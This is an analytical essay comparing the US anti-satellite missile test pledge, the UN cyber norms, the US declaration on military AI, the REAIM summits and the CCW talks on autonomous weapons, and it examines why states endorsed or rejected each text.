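A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies directly from Earth to its target. If it destroys a satellite, the debris can stay in orbit for decades and hit other satellites, whoever owns them. Only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed satellites this way. *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, a briefing by the Secure World Foundation, an American space sustainability organisation, reports that China's test in January 2007 created more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris. Over 2,500 of them were still in orbit 18 years later. Russia's test in November 2021 added more than 1,800, and the International Space Station had to move to avoid some of them the following June.

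Five months after the Russian test, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent anti-satellite (ASAT) missile testing" (White House, *New U.S. Commitment on Destructive Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Testing*, 2022). The United States may still fire a missile that deliberately passes close to a satellite, because such a test destroys nothing, and it may test weapons that attack from orbit, because they are not direct-ascent missiles. The pledge also covers only testing, so the United States may develop and build the missiles, and even use them in a war.

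The wording was deliberate. For *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, Sooi (2023) interviewed diplomats and experts from several camps. An official from a country allied with the United States said that Washington wanted to preserve some flexibility in space.

The pledge also required Washington to give up only something it no longer wanted to do, so it was a weak gesture of reassurance. According to SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022), the pledge made explicit what had been implicit American policy since 2008, when the United States last shot down a satellite. The Pentagon was among its earliest supporters, which makes sense because the U.S. military depends on satellites more than any other and so has the most to lose from debris.

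### 155 votes and 38 pledges

Canada made the same pledge in May 2022. New Zealand, Germany, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France had followed by December, according to Breaking Defense's *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote* (2022). The United States also took the idea to the United Nations. The resulting General Assembly resolution, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing* (2022), calls on all states to make the commitment as an "initial measure" and leaves room for legally binding agreements later.

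The UN General Assembly voted on 7 December 2022.

| Vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| For | 155 | The United States and its allies, but also Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Vietnam and many others |
| Against | 9 | Belarus, Bolivia, Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia, Syria |
| Abstained | 9 | India, Laos, Madagascar, Pakistan, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Sudan, Togo, Zimbabwe |
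| Did not vote | 20 | Including North Korea and Venezuela |

Many of the states that voted for the resolution belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries that stay out of great-power alliances. One of the movement's diplomats told Sooi that its delegations had started from a default of not voting in favour, because they did not want to be seen as voting for the United States. They dropped that default once one member spoke up for the resolution. American diplomats had also held briefings on how debris threatens every country's satellites, which persuaded South Africa among others, and they accepted so many suggestions for the text that, as one interviewee said, countries found it hard to refuse.

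An American rule thus won broad support partly because other states helped word it and could see that it served their own interests. Harris said the vote helped establish an international norm, SpaceNews reported. But far fewer governments have made the pledge themselves. Sooi counted 37 in October 2023, including the United States and the whole European Union, all of them Western states or their allies. By January 2025 the total was only 38. That is a fifth of the UN's members, well short of the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to tip. None of the other three countries that have destroyed satellites with missiles had made the pledge.

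Some holdouts feared looking like American followers. A South African representative told Sooi that states also hold back because officials in developing countries struggle to work out the pledge's technical and legal consequences, and because some may see it as a way to stop their countries from catching up.

### Why Russia, China and India stayed out

In a joint statement with five other governments in October 2022, Russia and China called the pledge a step in the right direction but insufficient. Sooi collected their objections and India's, which concern the pledge's content, its timing and its lack of legal force.

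All three governments found the content too narrow. Russia and China complained that the resolution left states free to develop, deploy and use anti-satellite weapons, and India wanted an agreement that covered all threats in space. An expert on Russia's position told Sooi that Moscow also worries about American missile defence and about satellites that help armies find targets. Ukraine's forces were relying on such satellites at the time, which in the expert's view gave Russia a reason to keep its anti-satellite missiles. The objection has some substance, because the pledge restricts the activity whose debris would hurt the United States most but does not restrict the American systems that Russia and China fear most.

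The complaint about timing is weaker. Russia argued that some states would have no shield while others kept their sword, meaning that the United States had finished testing and now wanted to stop everyone else. This argument fits Iran, which had never conducted an anti-satellite test, much better than Russia, which had destroyed a satellite five months before the pledge. China and India had also tested successfully.

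A Chinese interviewee argued that a state that already has the weapon would test again only to show resolve in a grave crisis, and that China wanted to keep that option. The interviewee also suspected that the United States could still destroy a satellite and call it something other than a test. In 2008 it had described its own shoot-down as a measure to protect people on the ground. Secure World Foundation (2025) notes that the United States has no acknowledged programme for direct-ascent anti-satellite weapons but does have missile defence interceptors in service. American crews can therefore practise much of what such an attack requires without breaking the pledge. But China has had a similar workaround since 2007, testing its missiles without destroying satellites.

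Russia and China said that only a binding agreement would be enough, such as their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space. But the lack of legal force seems not to have been the decisive objection, at least for Russia. The expert on Russia told Sooi that Moscow would have no interest in a binding agreement that covered only direct-ascent missiles. Russia also sponsors a non-binding pledge by states not to be the first to place weapons in space. A UN committee approved the latest version in 2024 by 123 votes to 52, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. On the same day, Russia and China voted against a British text on responsible behaviour in space, which passed by 166 to 8.

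The United States has been just as selective. It rejects the Chinese and Russian draft treaty partly because the draft lacks robust means of verification (Raju, 2026, *Space security governance*). The American pledge has no verification procedure either, although other countries would soon notice the debris from a test that broke it.

Sooi's interviewees said that rivalry played a part. According to the expert on Russia, one reason for the vote was that Russia's adversaries were promoting the resolution. The Chinese interviewee said that China would find it very hard to support an American initiative, and vice versa. Something similar happened in the Security Council in 2024, when Russia vetoed an American and Japanese resolution against nuclear weapons in space, which a 1967 treaty already forbids. TRT World's *US-Russia clash over space-bound bombs fails UNSC resolution* reports that Russia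 called the text politicised and that the council had rejected a Russian and Chinese amendment to cover all weapons. But Washington suspected Russia of developing such a weapon, so Russia may have objected to the content as much as to the sponsors.

These motives are difficult to separate, but rivalry with the sponsor and the content of the proposal explain the Russian and Chinese votes better than timing or legal form. India, by contrast, had less reason to object to the sponsor. It abstained and said it remained open to non-binding measures.

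### The race the pledge left open

No further destructive test of this kind against a satellite has become public since November 2021. That is weak evidence for the norm, since such tests were already rare. The United States shot down its satellite in 2008, and the next country to do so was India in 2019. Secure World Foundation also considers the missiles poor weapons, because everyone can see who fired them and the debris endangers the attacker's own satellites. Its *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* finds that armies at war have so far used only non-destructive means against satellites, such as jamming. It also discusses signs that China may have a new direct-ascent interceptor.

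Competition has moved to weapons the pledge does not cover. In September 2026 the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, disclosed that the United States has weapons in orbit, according to Reuters' *China tested new space weapon in orbit in October, sources say* (2026). The Trump administration is also developing Golden Dome, a missile defence system that would include interceptors in space.

In October China tested an orbital weapon. Fakti.bg's *China Tests Orbital Weapon to Intercept a Missile*, drawing on later Reuters reporting, says that a Chinese satellite launched a projectile at a missile launched from Earth. Reuters could not confirm a hit. American intelligence indicates that the weapon destroyed the missile, according to the New York Times account in 444's *Kína űrfegyvert tesztelt Amerika szerint* (2026). The test would not have broken the American pledge even if China had made it,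 because the weapon started in orbit and its target was not a satellite. Russia, China and India had complained that the pledge was too narrow, and events have supported their complaint, though China was one of the states that used the gap.

Diplomacy has made little progress. CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* reports that China responded to questions about the test by repeating its call for a binding treaty, while President Trump said the United States was also testing "a lot of things in space". Raju notes that in 2025 the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the General Assembly's annual resolution on preventing an arms race in space. The United States objected to the resolution's mention of the Chinese and Russian draft treaty. TRT Haber's *Uzayda savaş tehlikesi* reports that Russia announced another draft resolution in September 2026,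 this one for a complete ban on weapons in space.

### Eleven norms that rivals wrote together

Russia first put cyber security on the UN's agenda in 1998. From 2004 the UN convened small groups of government experts, working by consensus, to discuss it. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* counts six such groups. The group that reported in 2015 agreed on eleven voluntary norms. Its twenty members included the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Israel and Pakistan.

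Most of the eleven norms describe what states should do, such as helping a country under attack that asks for assistance and reporting flaws in software. A few restrict what states do, and the best known of these concerns critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water supplies and hospitals. It says that a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that violates the state's obligations under international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public.

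Governments generally treat this as a peacetime rule, since the laws of war determine what an army may attack once fighting starts. Its last condition is important because states disagree about what international law forbids in cyberspace. The rule does not cover spying. Read literally, it also does not cover planting code in a power grid for later use, since nothing has yet been damaged.

UN members came to accept the norms as shared rules in several steps. In December 2015 the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all members to be guided by the experts' report. The next group of experts failed to agree in 2017, mainly over how international law applies. In 2018 majorities in the General Assembly approved both an expert group proposed by the United States and a working group proposed by Russia, which was open to every UN member. In 2021 both forums reaffirmed the norms by consensus,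 although they could have produced competing rules.

A second working group later adopted its final report, again by consensus, on 11 July 2025 (Meyer 2026, in *Global Cyber Security*). The report confirmed the eleven norms and set up a permanent UN body on cyber security, the Global Mechanism, according to WiredGov's *UN Norms*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in July 2026.

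The UN setting probably made agreement easier for China. The Transatlantic Leadership Network (2026) says Beijing treats the UN as the only legitimate forum for multilateral diplomacy and puts sovereignty and non-interference first. Norms against interfering with other states' infrastructure, drafted by UN experts including one from China, suited both preferences. But the governments may not all have agreed to the same thing. Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis argue in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016) that a norm is a continuing process in which an agreed text is only one step, and that parties can support the same norm for different reasons.

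### Conduct under the cyber norms

On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the experts' report, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 people in western Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence over this attack and over NotPetya, destructive software that spread from Ukraine around the world in 2017 and disabled shipping terminals and hospital computers. Russia denies responsibility. At the time, it also denied that it was fighting in Ukraine, so it could hardly have claimed that the norm did not apply because the two countries were at war.

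The evidence about the other great powers concerns preparation for attacks more than actual damage. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had gained access to American infrastructure so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. China denied this. In 2019 the New York Times had reported that the United States was placing code in Russia's power grid for a similar purpose, which President Trump denied. Such operations may comply with the norm as written, but they are hard to reconcile with its purpose.

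SIPRI's *Cyber and digital technologies*, a survey of 2025 by a Swedish peace research institute, describes a worsening situation. Russia and Ukraine persistently attacked each other's networks. India and Pakistan openly combined cyber operations with fighting for the first time, and Iran and Israel also used cyber operations during their confrontation. These cases have little bearing on a peacetime norm. The espionage campaigns that SIPRI found outside the war zones are more relevant, because it thinks some of the intruders may have been preparing for future conflicts. Meyer concludes that technology and great-power rivalry have outpaced efforts to devise norms.

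It is still reasonable to think the norms have had some effect. Governments accused of peacetime attacks on infrastructure deny them rather than defend them as legitimate, which Finnemore and Sikkink would count as a sign of a norm. The contrast between this secrecy and India and Pakistan's openness in wartime also suggests an effect. But states have other reasons for secrecy, since admitting an attack invites retaliation and may reveal how they got in.

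More governments also publicly name the states they hold responsible for cyber operations. SIPRI reports that these accusations increased in 2025 and that 35 states have published their views on how international law applies in cyberspace. An accusation carries more force when the accused government has endorsed the standard it is said to have broken.

The firmest evidence comes from regional organisations. *How the EU implements the UN cyber norms*, published by interface, reports that ASEAN has published a checklist for implementing the norms and that the African Union is drafting guidelines, though it also finds that implementation remains difficult. This work mostly concerns duties that serve a country's own interest, such as protecting its power grid. It may make attacks harder without making any government less willing to attempt them. *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*, from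 the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that the growing use of AI by attackers and defenders does not fit neatly into the UN's framework for cyberspace, which includes the norms.

### What joint drafting changed

The two records differ on almost every point except legal force, which neither rule has.

| | Anti-satellite pledge | Cyber norms |
|---|---|---|
| Original author | The United States | Experts from twenty governments |
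| Support | 155 votes, 38 pledges | All UN members, by consensus |
| Russia and China | Voted against | Endorsed the text repeatedly |
| Visibility of a breach | Debris that many countries can track | Often disputed and easy to deny |
| Conduct since | No publicly known destructive test | Attacks on infrastructure and preparations for more |

Joint drafting seems to have helped with distrust of motive. Russia and China described the anti-satellite pledge as an American trick, but they could not easily say the same of the cyber norms, because their own experts had helped write them and could have blocked any line. Bad relations alone do not explain the difference. Russia's invasion of Ukraine soured the space negotiations in 2022, but the cyber working group still reached consensus in 2025, in the war's fourth year.

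Russia and China may have accepted the cyber norms partly because the norms were vague and harder to enforce than the anti-satellite pledge. A government gives up very little by endorsing a vague rule that it expects to be able to deny breaking. The anti-satellite pledge is also narrow and voluntary, but a state that broke it would leave thousands of pieces of debris in orbit as evidence. Two cases are too few to show how much it mattered on its own who drafted the rules.

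Drafting the cyber rule jointly did not reduce states' distrust of each other's compliance. That rule, which Russia and China endorsed, has the worse compliance record, while no country is publicly known to have broken the anti-satellite rule they rejected. This is probably because destroying satellites with missiles has little military value and everyone would notice, whereas access to a rival's power grid could be very useful in a war and may stay hidden for years.

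Military AI resembles cyber operations more than anti-satellite tests, because it is valuable and consists largely of software, in which violations are hard to detect. Yet the United States began with its own declaration on military AI in 2023, much as it had with satellites. A text drafted jointly with China would be more likely to win Chinese support, but the cyber norms suggest that both governments could sign it and keep preparing to do what it forbids.

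## The US declaration on military AI and the REAIM summits

On 15 and 16 February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Representatives of 80 states attended, and most, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a general text about using AI responsibly. On the second day, the United States presented a more specific declaration, which China did not endorse. Both texts were political commitments. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present initially endorsed the closing text, and the United States and China both declined to do so.

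### What the American declaration covers

The United States reissued its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, with ten measures. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain each measure in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Both were Pentagon officials, Steene had helped develop the declaration, and they say openly that they want to promote it. Their paper is therefore a better guide to what the American government meant than to how well the declaration would work.

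Governments that endorse the declaration agree that their armed forces should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure they use AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of the most consequential systems, including weapons. People who use AI or approve its use should be trained well enough not to accept its recommendations automatically. Each system should have a defined purpose, and armed forces should test it for that purpose throughout its life. They should also be able to respond if a deployed system does something unintended, for example by switching it off. Governments promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they are carrying out these measures.

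The measures apply to all military AI, including payroll software, which explains some of the wording. For instance, governments pledge to minimise only "unintended" bias, because an army might deliberately build promotion software that favours officers with language skills.

The declaration does not prohibit any weapon or use, and it does not require a person to approve an attack. Steene and Jenks stress that it adds nothing to states' legal obligations. They read the measure on audits as meaning that an army's own defence personnel should be able to examine the data and methods behind its AI, but that nobody else needs that access. Other governments would have no way to check, so the declaration does very little about distrust over whether states comply.

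The February version was stronger than the November version, which dropped three of its provisions. The February text, reproduced in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and for appropriate levels of human judgement in the use of military AI. It also proposed that governments discuss how to apply the practices to their exports. The United States had said it would take comments from other governments, and it may have made the cuts to win more of them over. Dropping the sentence on exports matters for distrust of supply, because the declaration now contains nothing about what a seller of military AI owes to the countries that depend on it.

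Much of what remained was already American policy, so the United States was asking other states to promise what it had already decided to do, as it had with the anti-satellite pledge. The measure on senior oversight resembles Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Pentagon rule that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The measure on bias comes from ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

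### Who endorsed it

The declaration attracted more governments than the anti-satellite pledge did. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reports that 32 states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023 and 47 had done so later that month. *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) reports 54 endorsements by March 2024, when the State Department brought together 161 participants from 60 countries to plan three working groups.

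The endorsers were mostly American allies and partners. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari et al., 2026) lists every EU member, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among them. EU members made up half of the 54. The U.S. State Department (2023) also listed Singapore and four African countries: Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. Bahrain and Austria agreed to help chair the working groups. Austria wants a treaty banning some autonomous weapons, and it evidently did not think endorsing a voluntary text would undermine that aim.

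The State Department's November 2023 list of endorsing states did not include China, Russia, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia or South Africa. Israel and Ukraine had not endorsed the declaration at the start of that month either. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggests that Israel and Ukraine held back because they were using AI in their wars, and that China and Russia may have objected more to who wrote the declaration than to what it said. China's conduct in The Hague seems to support the point about authorship, since it endorsed the REAIM summit's voluntary text on military AI but not the American one, which was also voluntary. But the American text was more demanding, so the comparison does not show whether China objected to its author or its content.

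### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Hague summit's Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) asks for very little. In most of its 25 points, it recognises a problem, welcomes other people's work or encourages further discussion. Its firmest commitment is to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. It also notes that an army may be at a disadvantage if it adopts AI too late and may cause accidental harm if it does so too early.

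Fifty-seven states endorsed the text, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. The organisers did not invite Russia. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse the text, and Israel also opted out, according to Ynetnews (2023). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the commitments weak.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a firmer text, the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, 2024). In it, governments acknowledge that responsible use includes measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", and call it especially crucial to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The nuclear passage closely follows the sentence that the United States had cut from its own declaration ten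 months earlier. More than 90 states were represented and 61 supported the text, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). Those 61 are just short of Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point of a third of UN members. China took part in the ministers' discussion but did not endorse the text.

Spain, which hosted the third summit, wanted to turn the agreed principles into practical measures. Pathways to Action (REAIM, 2026) therefore recommends that governments write testing requirements into their purchasing rules, keep records that allow investigators to trace what an AI system did, and appoint an official to coordinate responsible use. It also suggests voluntary steps to build trust between states, such as visiting one another's facilities and arranging ways to communicate in a crisis. Governments need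 to share information only "where consistent with national security".

The Spanish text is, however, weaker than the Korean one on human control. It does not mention nuclear weapons. It says that AI should support human judgement and not replace it, but applies this only to systems that advise commanders, and it lets the degree of human involvement vary with the circumstances.

| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China | Human role | Nuclear weapons |
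|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Humans remain responsible and accountable | Not mentioned |
| US declaration, November 2023 version | 54 by March 2024 | Sponsor | No | Users have the training to make informed judgements | Not mentioned |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No | Human judgement and control over the use of force | Human control |
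| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35, later 45 | No | No | An appropriate degree of human involvement | Not mentioned |

China signed in 2023, though some later reporting implies that it stayed out that year as well. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, written at the time, lists it among the signatories.

The nuclear provision was missing even though a commission of experts that the Dutch government set up after the first summit had recommended a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean research institute, calls the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That may explain why there was no call for a binding agreement, but not why even the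 voluntary wording disappeared, since four nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, had accepted it in Seoul.

### Why support fell

More states endorsed the A Coruña declaration after the summit. RSIS counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) eventually reached 45, including Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan and Türkiye. Some governments had apparently needed more time. But the Seoul summit had 61 endorsements within two days, so delays explain only part of the difference between the two summits.

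Distrust of the sponsors is a poor explanation for the rest. The sponsors were Spain, the Netherlands and South Korea, and support fell even though the United States was absent. Its absence should have made it easier to join for any government that had avoided REAIM because it saw it as an American project. India and South Africa, which had not joined in The Hague, are not on the Spanish list either.

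The same explanation works only partly for China. China may have objected to three provisions that were new in Seoul. The first concerned nuclear weapons, although Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden two months later that humans should control the decision to use them. The second acknowledged the American declaration. The third called for controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring dangerous military AI, and China, already subject to American restrictions on advanced chips, might have thought this was aimed at it. The 2026 A Coruña text contains none of these provisions, but China still declined to endorse it, so it must have objected to something else, perhaps to making more detailed promises about its armed forces or to negotiating outside the UN.

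Sponsorship may still have helped slightly. Kenya and Pakistan each co-hosted one of the regional consultations that preceded the A Coruña summit, and both endorsed the summit's text. Pakistan had also endorsed the Seoul text, but as of November 2023 it had not endorsed the American declaration. Governments that helped run the process may have trusted it more, although those that offered to host were probably already sympathetic.

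Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans offered a different explanation. According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), a Reuters report from the summit, he said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

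The texts make this explanation less convincing. The Seoul text had stronger language on human control and nuclear weapons than the A Coruña text, yet it won more support. The A Coruña text is more concrete about testing, training and record-keeping, which cost money and might reveal how an army works. But the American declaration contained much the same commitments in 2023, and 54 governments agreed to them. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with AI-enabled drones and has more reason than most to avoid limits, endorsed both the Seoul and A Coruña texts.

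Governments may have worried that the recommendations would lead to stricter demands. For example, a harmless recommendation to keep records could later become a demand to show them to someone. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, find that not all states want to specify guardrails at all. Such reluctance probably explains the absence of the United States, whose government had said it disliked international AI rules, better than it explains the absence of US allies.

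For the allies, relations with Washington seem to have mattered more. Several delegates and other attendees told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The summit took place soon after a crisis over a possible American annexation of Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn add in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that governments unsure of their standing with the great powers find it hard to sign principles those powers might oppose. This reluctance differs from distrust of a sponsor, because a government might like the text and trust Spain but still not want to annoy the United States.

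The list of endorsers offers some support for this. Seven European NATO members are missing from it: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. All seven had endorsed the American declaration, so they had not always objected to promises of this sort. The three Baltic states and Poland also depend heavily on American protection against Russia. The main change for them since 2023 was the position of the United States.

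This explanation has limits. Japan, South Korea and Britain also rely on American protection, yet they endorsed the text, as did Finland and Norway, which border Russia. Even if all seven missing European states had endorsed in Seoul, they and the United States would account for only half of the net fall of 16. The delegates who spoke to Reuters were describing other governments' motives as well as their own, and they may have found it easier to blame Washington than to admit doubts about the text.

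Another possibility is that governments had moved their attention to the UN, where the General Assembly had adopted resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. Afina (2026), in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, reports that in the 2025 consultations many states preferred to hold intergovernmental talks through the UN rather than through outside initiatives, and that participants did not want REAIM to duplicate UN processes. RSIS calls this explanation misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea had themselves sponsored the UN resolutions to bring ideas from the summits to more countries.

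RSIS shows that the organisers did not intend the two forums to compete, but other governments may have treated them as competitors. China had recommended working through the UN as early as 2023. Still, endorsing a voluntary text takes little effort and would not have stopped any government from also working at the UN. A government that prefers the UN has a reason to send a smaller delegation, but little reason to withhold its endorsement unless it also thinks that rules drafted elsewhere lack legitimacy. China may think so, but Poland and Estonia probably do not, since they had endorsed a declaration written in Washington.

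### When the first sponsor leaves

The Trump administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn the American declaration. But Grantland and colleagues report that the administration complained in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations, and by February 2026 Horowitz and Kahn were describing the declaration's training and support for other countries as work "previously done". In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revoked some of Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) sees signs of greater caution in that memorandum and an executive order from the same week, but the caution concerns how Washington manages advanced AI at home, not what it promises other governments.

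This quiet exit is possible because the declaration is voluntary. A government that loses interest in such a declaration can stop holding meetings about it without giving the notice required of states that left the landmine treaty. Other states then cannot be sure whether it still considers itself committed, and they have no announcement to object to.

The most immediate loss is the practical support that came with the American declaration, which included working groups, regular meetings and help for governments that had no policy on military AI. RSIS had already warned, in *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), that the Seoul text would achieve little unless governments paid to carry it out. Horowitz and Kahn propose that REAIM take over some of the American work, and they advise the middle powers that run it not to worry too much about whether the United States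 and China take part.

That advice is sound for measures that help a military whatever its rivals do. An air force gains from testing its software and training its operators even if no other country does so, and it can learn how from Spain or South Korea as well as from the United States. The advice is less helpful for a rule that puts a military at a disadvantage if its rivals ignore it, because middle powers cannot reassure one another about what the United States and China will do.

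A sponsor's departure also weakens the pressure on other states. American diplomats can hardly urge China to accept a standard their own government no longer promotes, and Chinese diplomats can cite the American absence to justify their own. Governments that endorsed the declaration partly to please Washington have lost that reason to carry it out. Because the change came with a new president, other states have reason to discount the next American pledge, even a sincere one.

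The United States could still keep its reviews of autonomous weapons even if it abandoned the declaration, because the Pentagon first required senior officials to conduct them in 2012, long before it encouraged other countries to adopt similar oversight. Other governments would have difficulty finding out whether the reviews continued, because the declaration gave them no right to check.

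## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Unlike the American declaration and the REAIM texts, which were voluntary from the start, the Geneva talks under the CCW could in principle produce binding law. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all parties to the convention and take part in the talks. In September 2026 the parties' experts agreed for the first time on the elements of a possible rule on autonomous weapons. In November the parties gave themselves two more years to turn those elements into an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

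### From informal meetings to a draft text

CCW parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and their experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has led the discussions since 2017. Its members represent their governments and, like the convention's parties, decide by consensus.

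In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. One is that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to autonomous weapons. Another is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The principles required few armies, if any, to change anything. In 2021, at the review conference they hold every five years, CCW parties could agree only on ten more days of talks in 2022. Russia and other opponents of new rules had blocked the group from submitting a report on its work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

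The parties gave the group a clearer task in 2023. The group had until the end of 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be legally binding. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it as delegations argued.

That text followed the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for this structure but continuing disagreement about which weapons belong in each tier. In the narrowest version, the prohibition covers only weapons that no army could use without violating humanitarian law. Using such weapons is already illegal, so the prohibition would mostly restate existing law.

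The ICRC wants the first tier to introduce new prohibitions on all autonomous weapons that target people and all those whose behaviour users cannot predict. A sentry gun that shoots anyone who enters a zone would be illegal, however accurate it was. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would fall into the second tier, with limits on where and for how long it could operate. A government's support for a two-tier approach is therefore little guide to its position until it explains which weapons it would put in the first tier.

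### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

The GGE's title and mandate refer to "lethal" autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word, while most states wanted to drop it. The majority argued that whether a weapon kills depends on how soldiers use it, and that the word could create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. The ICRC proposed keeping "lethal" but adding that a system still counts when its use causes no deaths. The group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and the final text both included a provision of this kind, which leaves "lethal" mainly as a label.

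Delegates also argued about the phrase "identify, select and engage". Identifying means recognising possible targets, selecting means choosing one, and engaging means attacking it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the rules to cover only weapons that do all three, because broader rules might also cover ordinary guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, so including the word "identify" could only narrow the rules.

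Suppose an officer marks ten vehicles on a screen as enemy tanks, and a drone then decides which one to hit. If a weapon must identify targets itself, as well as select them, to count as autonomous, the officer's government can argue that the drone doesn't qualify because a person did the identifying. The December draft restored "identify" but added that a system still counts if an operator sets the parameters of the target. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers doubted this addition would rule out that argument.

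In den Bosch gave his own reading on 4 September 2026, hours before the group adopted its report. According to the UN transcript, he said that the description depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on a system's purpose or main function. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have picked, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the machine selects. A system that selects within a class counts as an autonomous weapon. On this reading, the drone sent against ten marked tanks probably falls outside the description, and one sent to attack any tank in a valley falls inside.

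This description is broad enough that it could cover a drone with an autonomous mode, even if its crew nearly always flies it by hand. Armies may have been able to accept the description because the text attaches so few consequences to it.

### Whether human control is already a legal duty

The hardest dispute concerned human control. Some states had long called for "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decisions by a person. Others said that the human involvement needed depends on the circumstances. In den Bosch offered the term "context-appropriate human control and judgement" as a compromise, and most states accepted it but then disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgement. The United States argued that these are useful ways of complying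 with the law but are not required by it.

Austria's side can point out that humanitarian law places obligations on people and states. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. That comparison takes judgement, so someone must know enough about the attack to make it. The American side can reply that the law mostly concerns outcomes. If a commander has good reason to expect a weapon to strike only tanks in an empty desert, no existing treaty obliges anyone to watch each shot. A strict requirement for human control could even rule out a system that makes fewer mistakes than a person.

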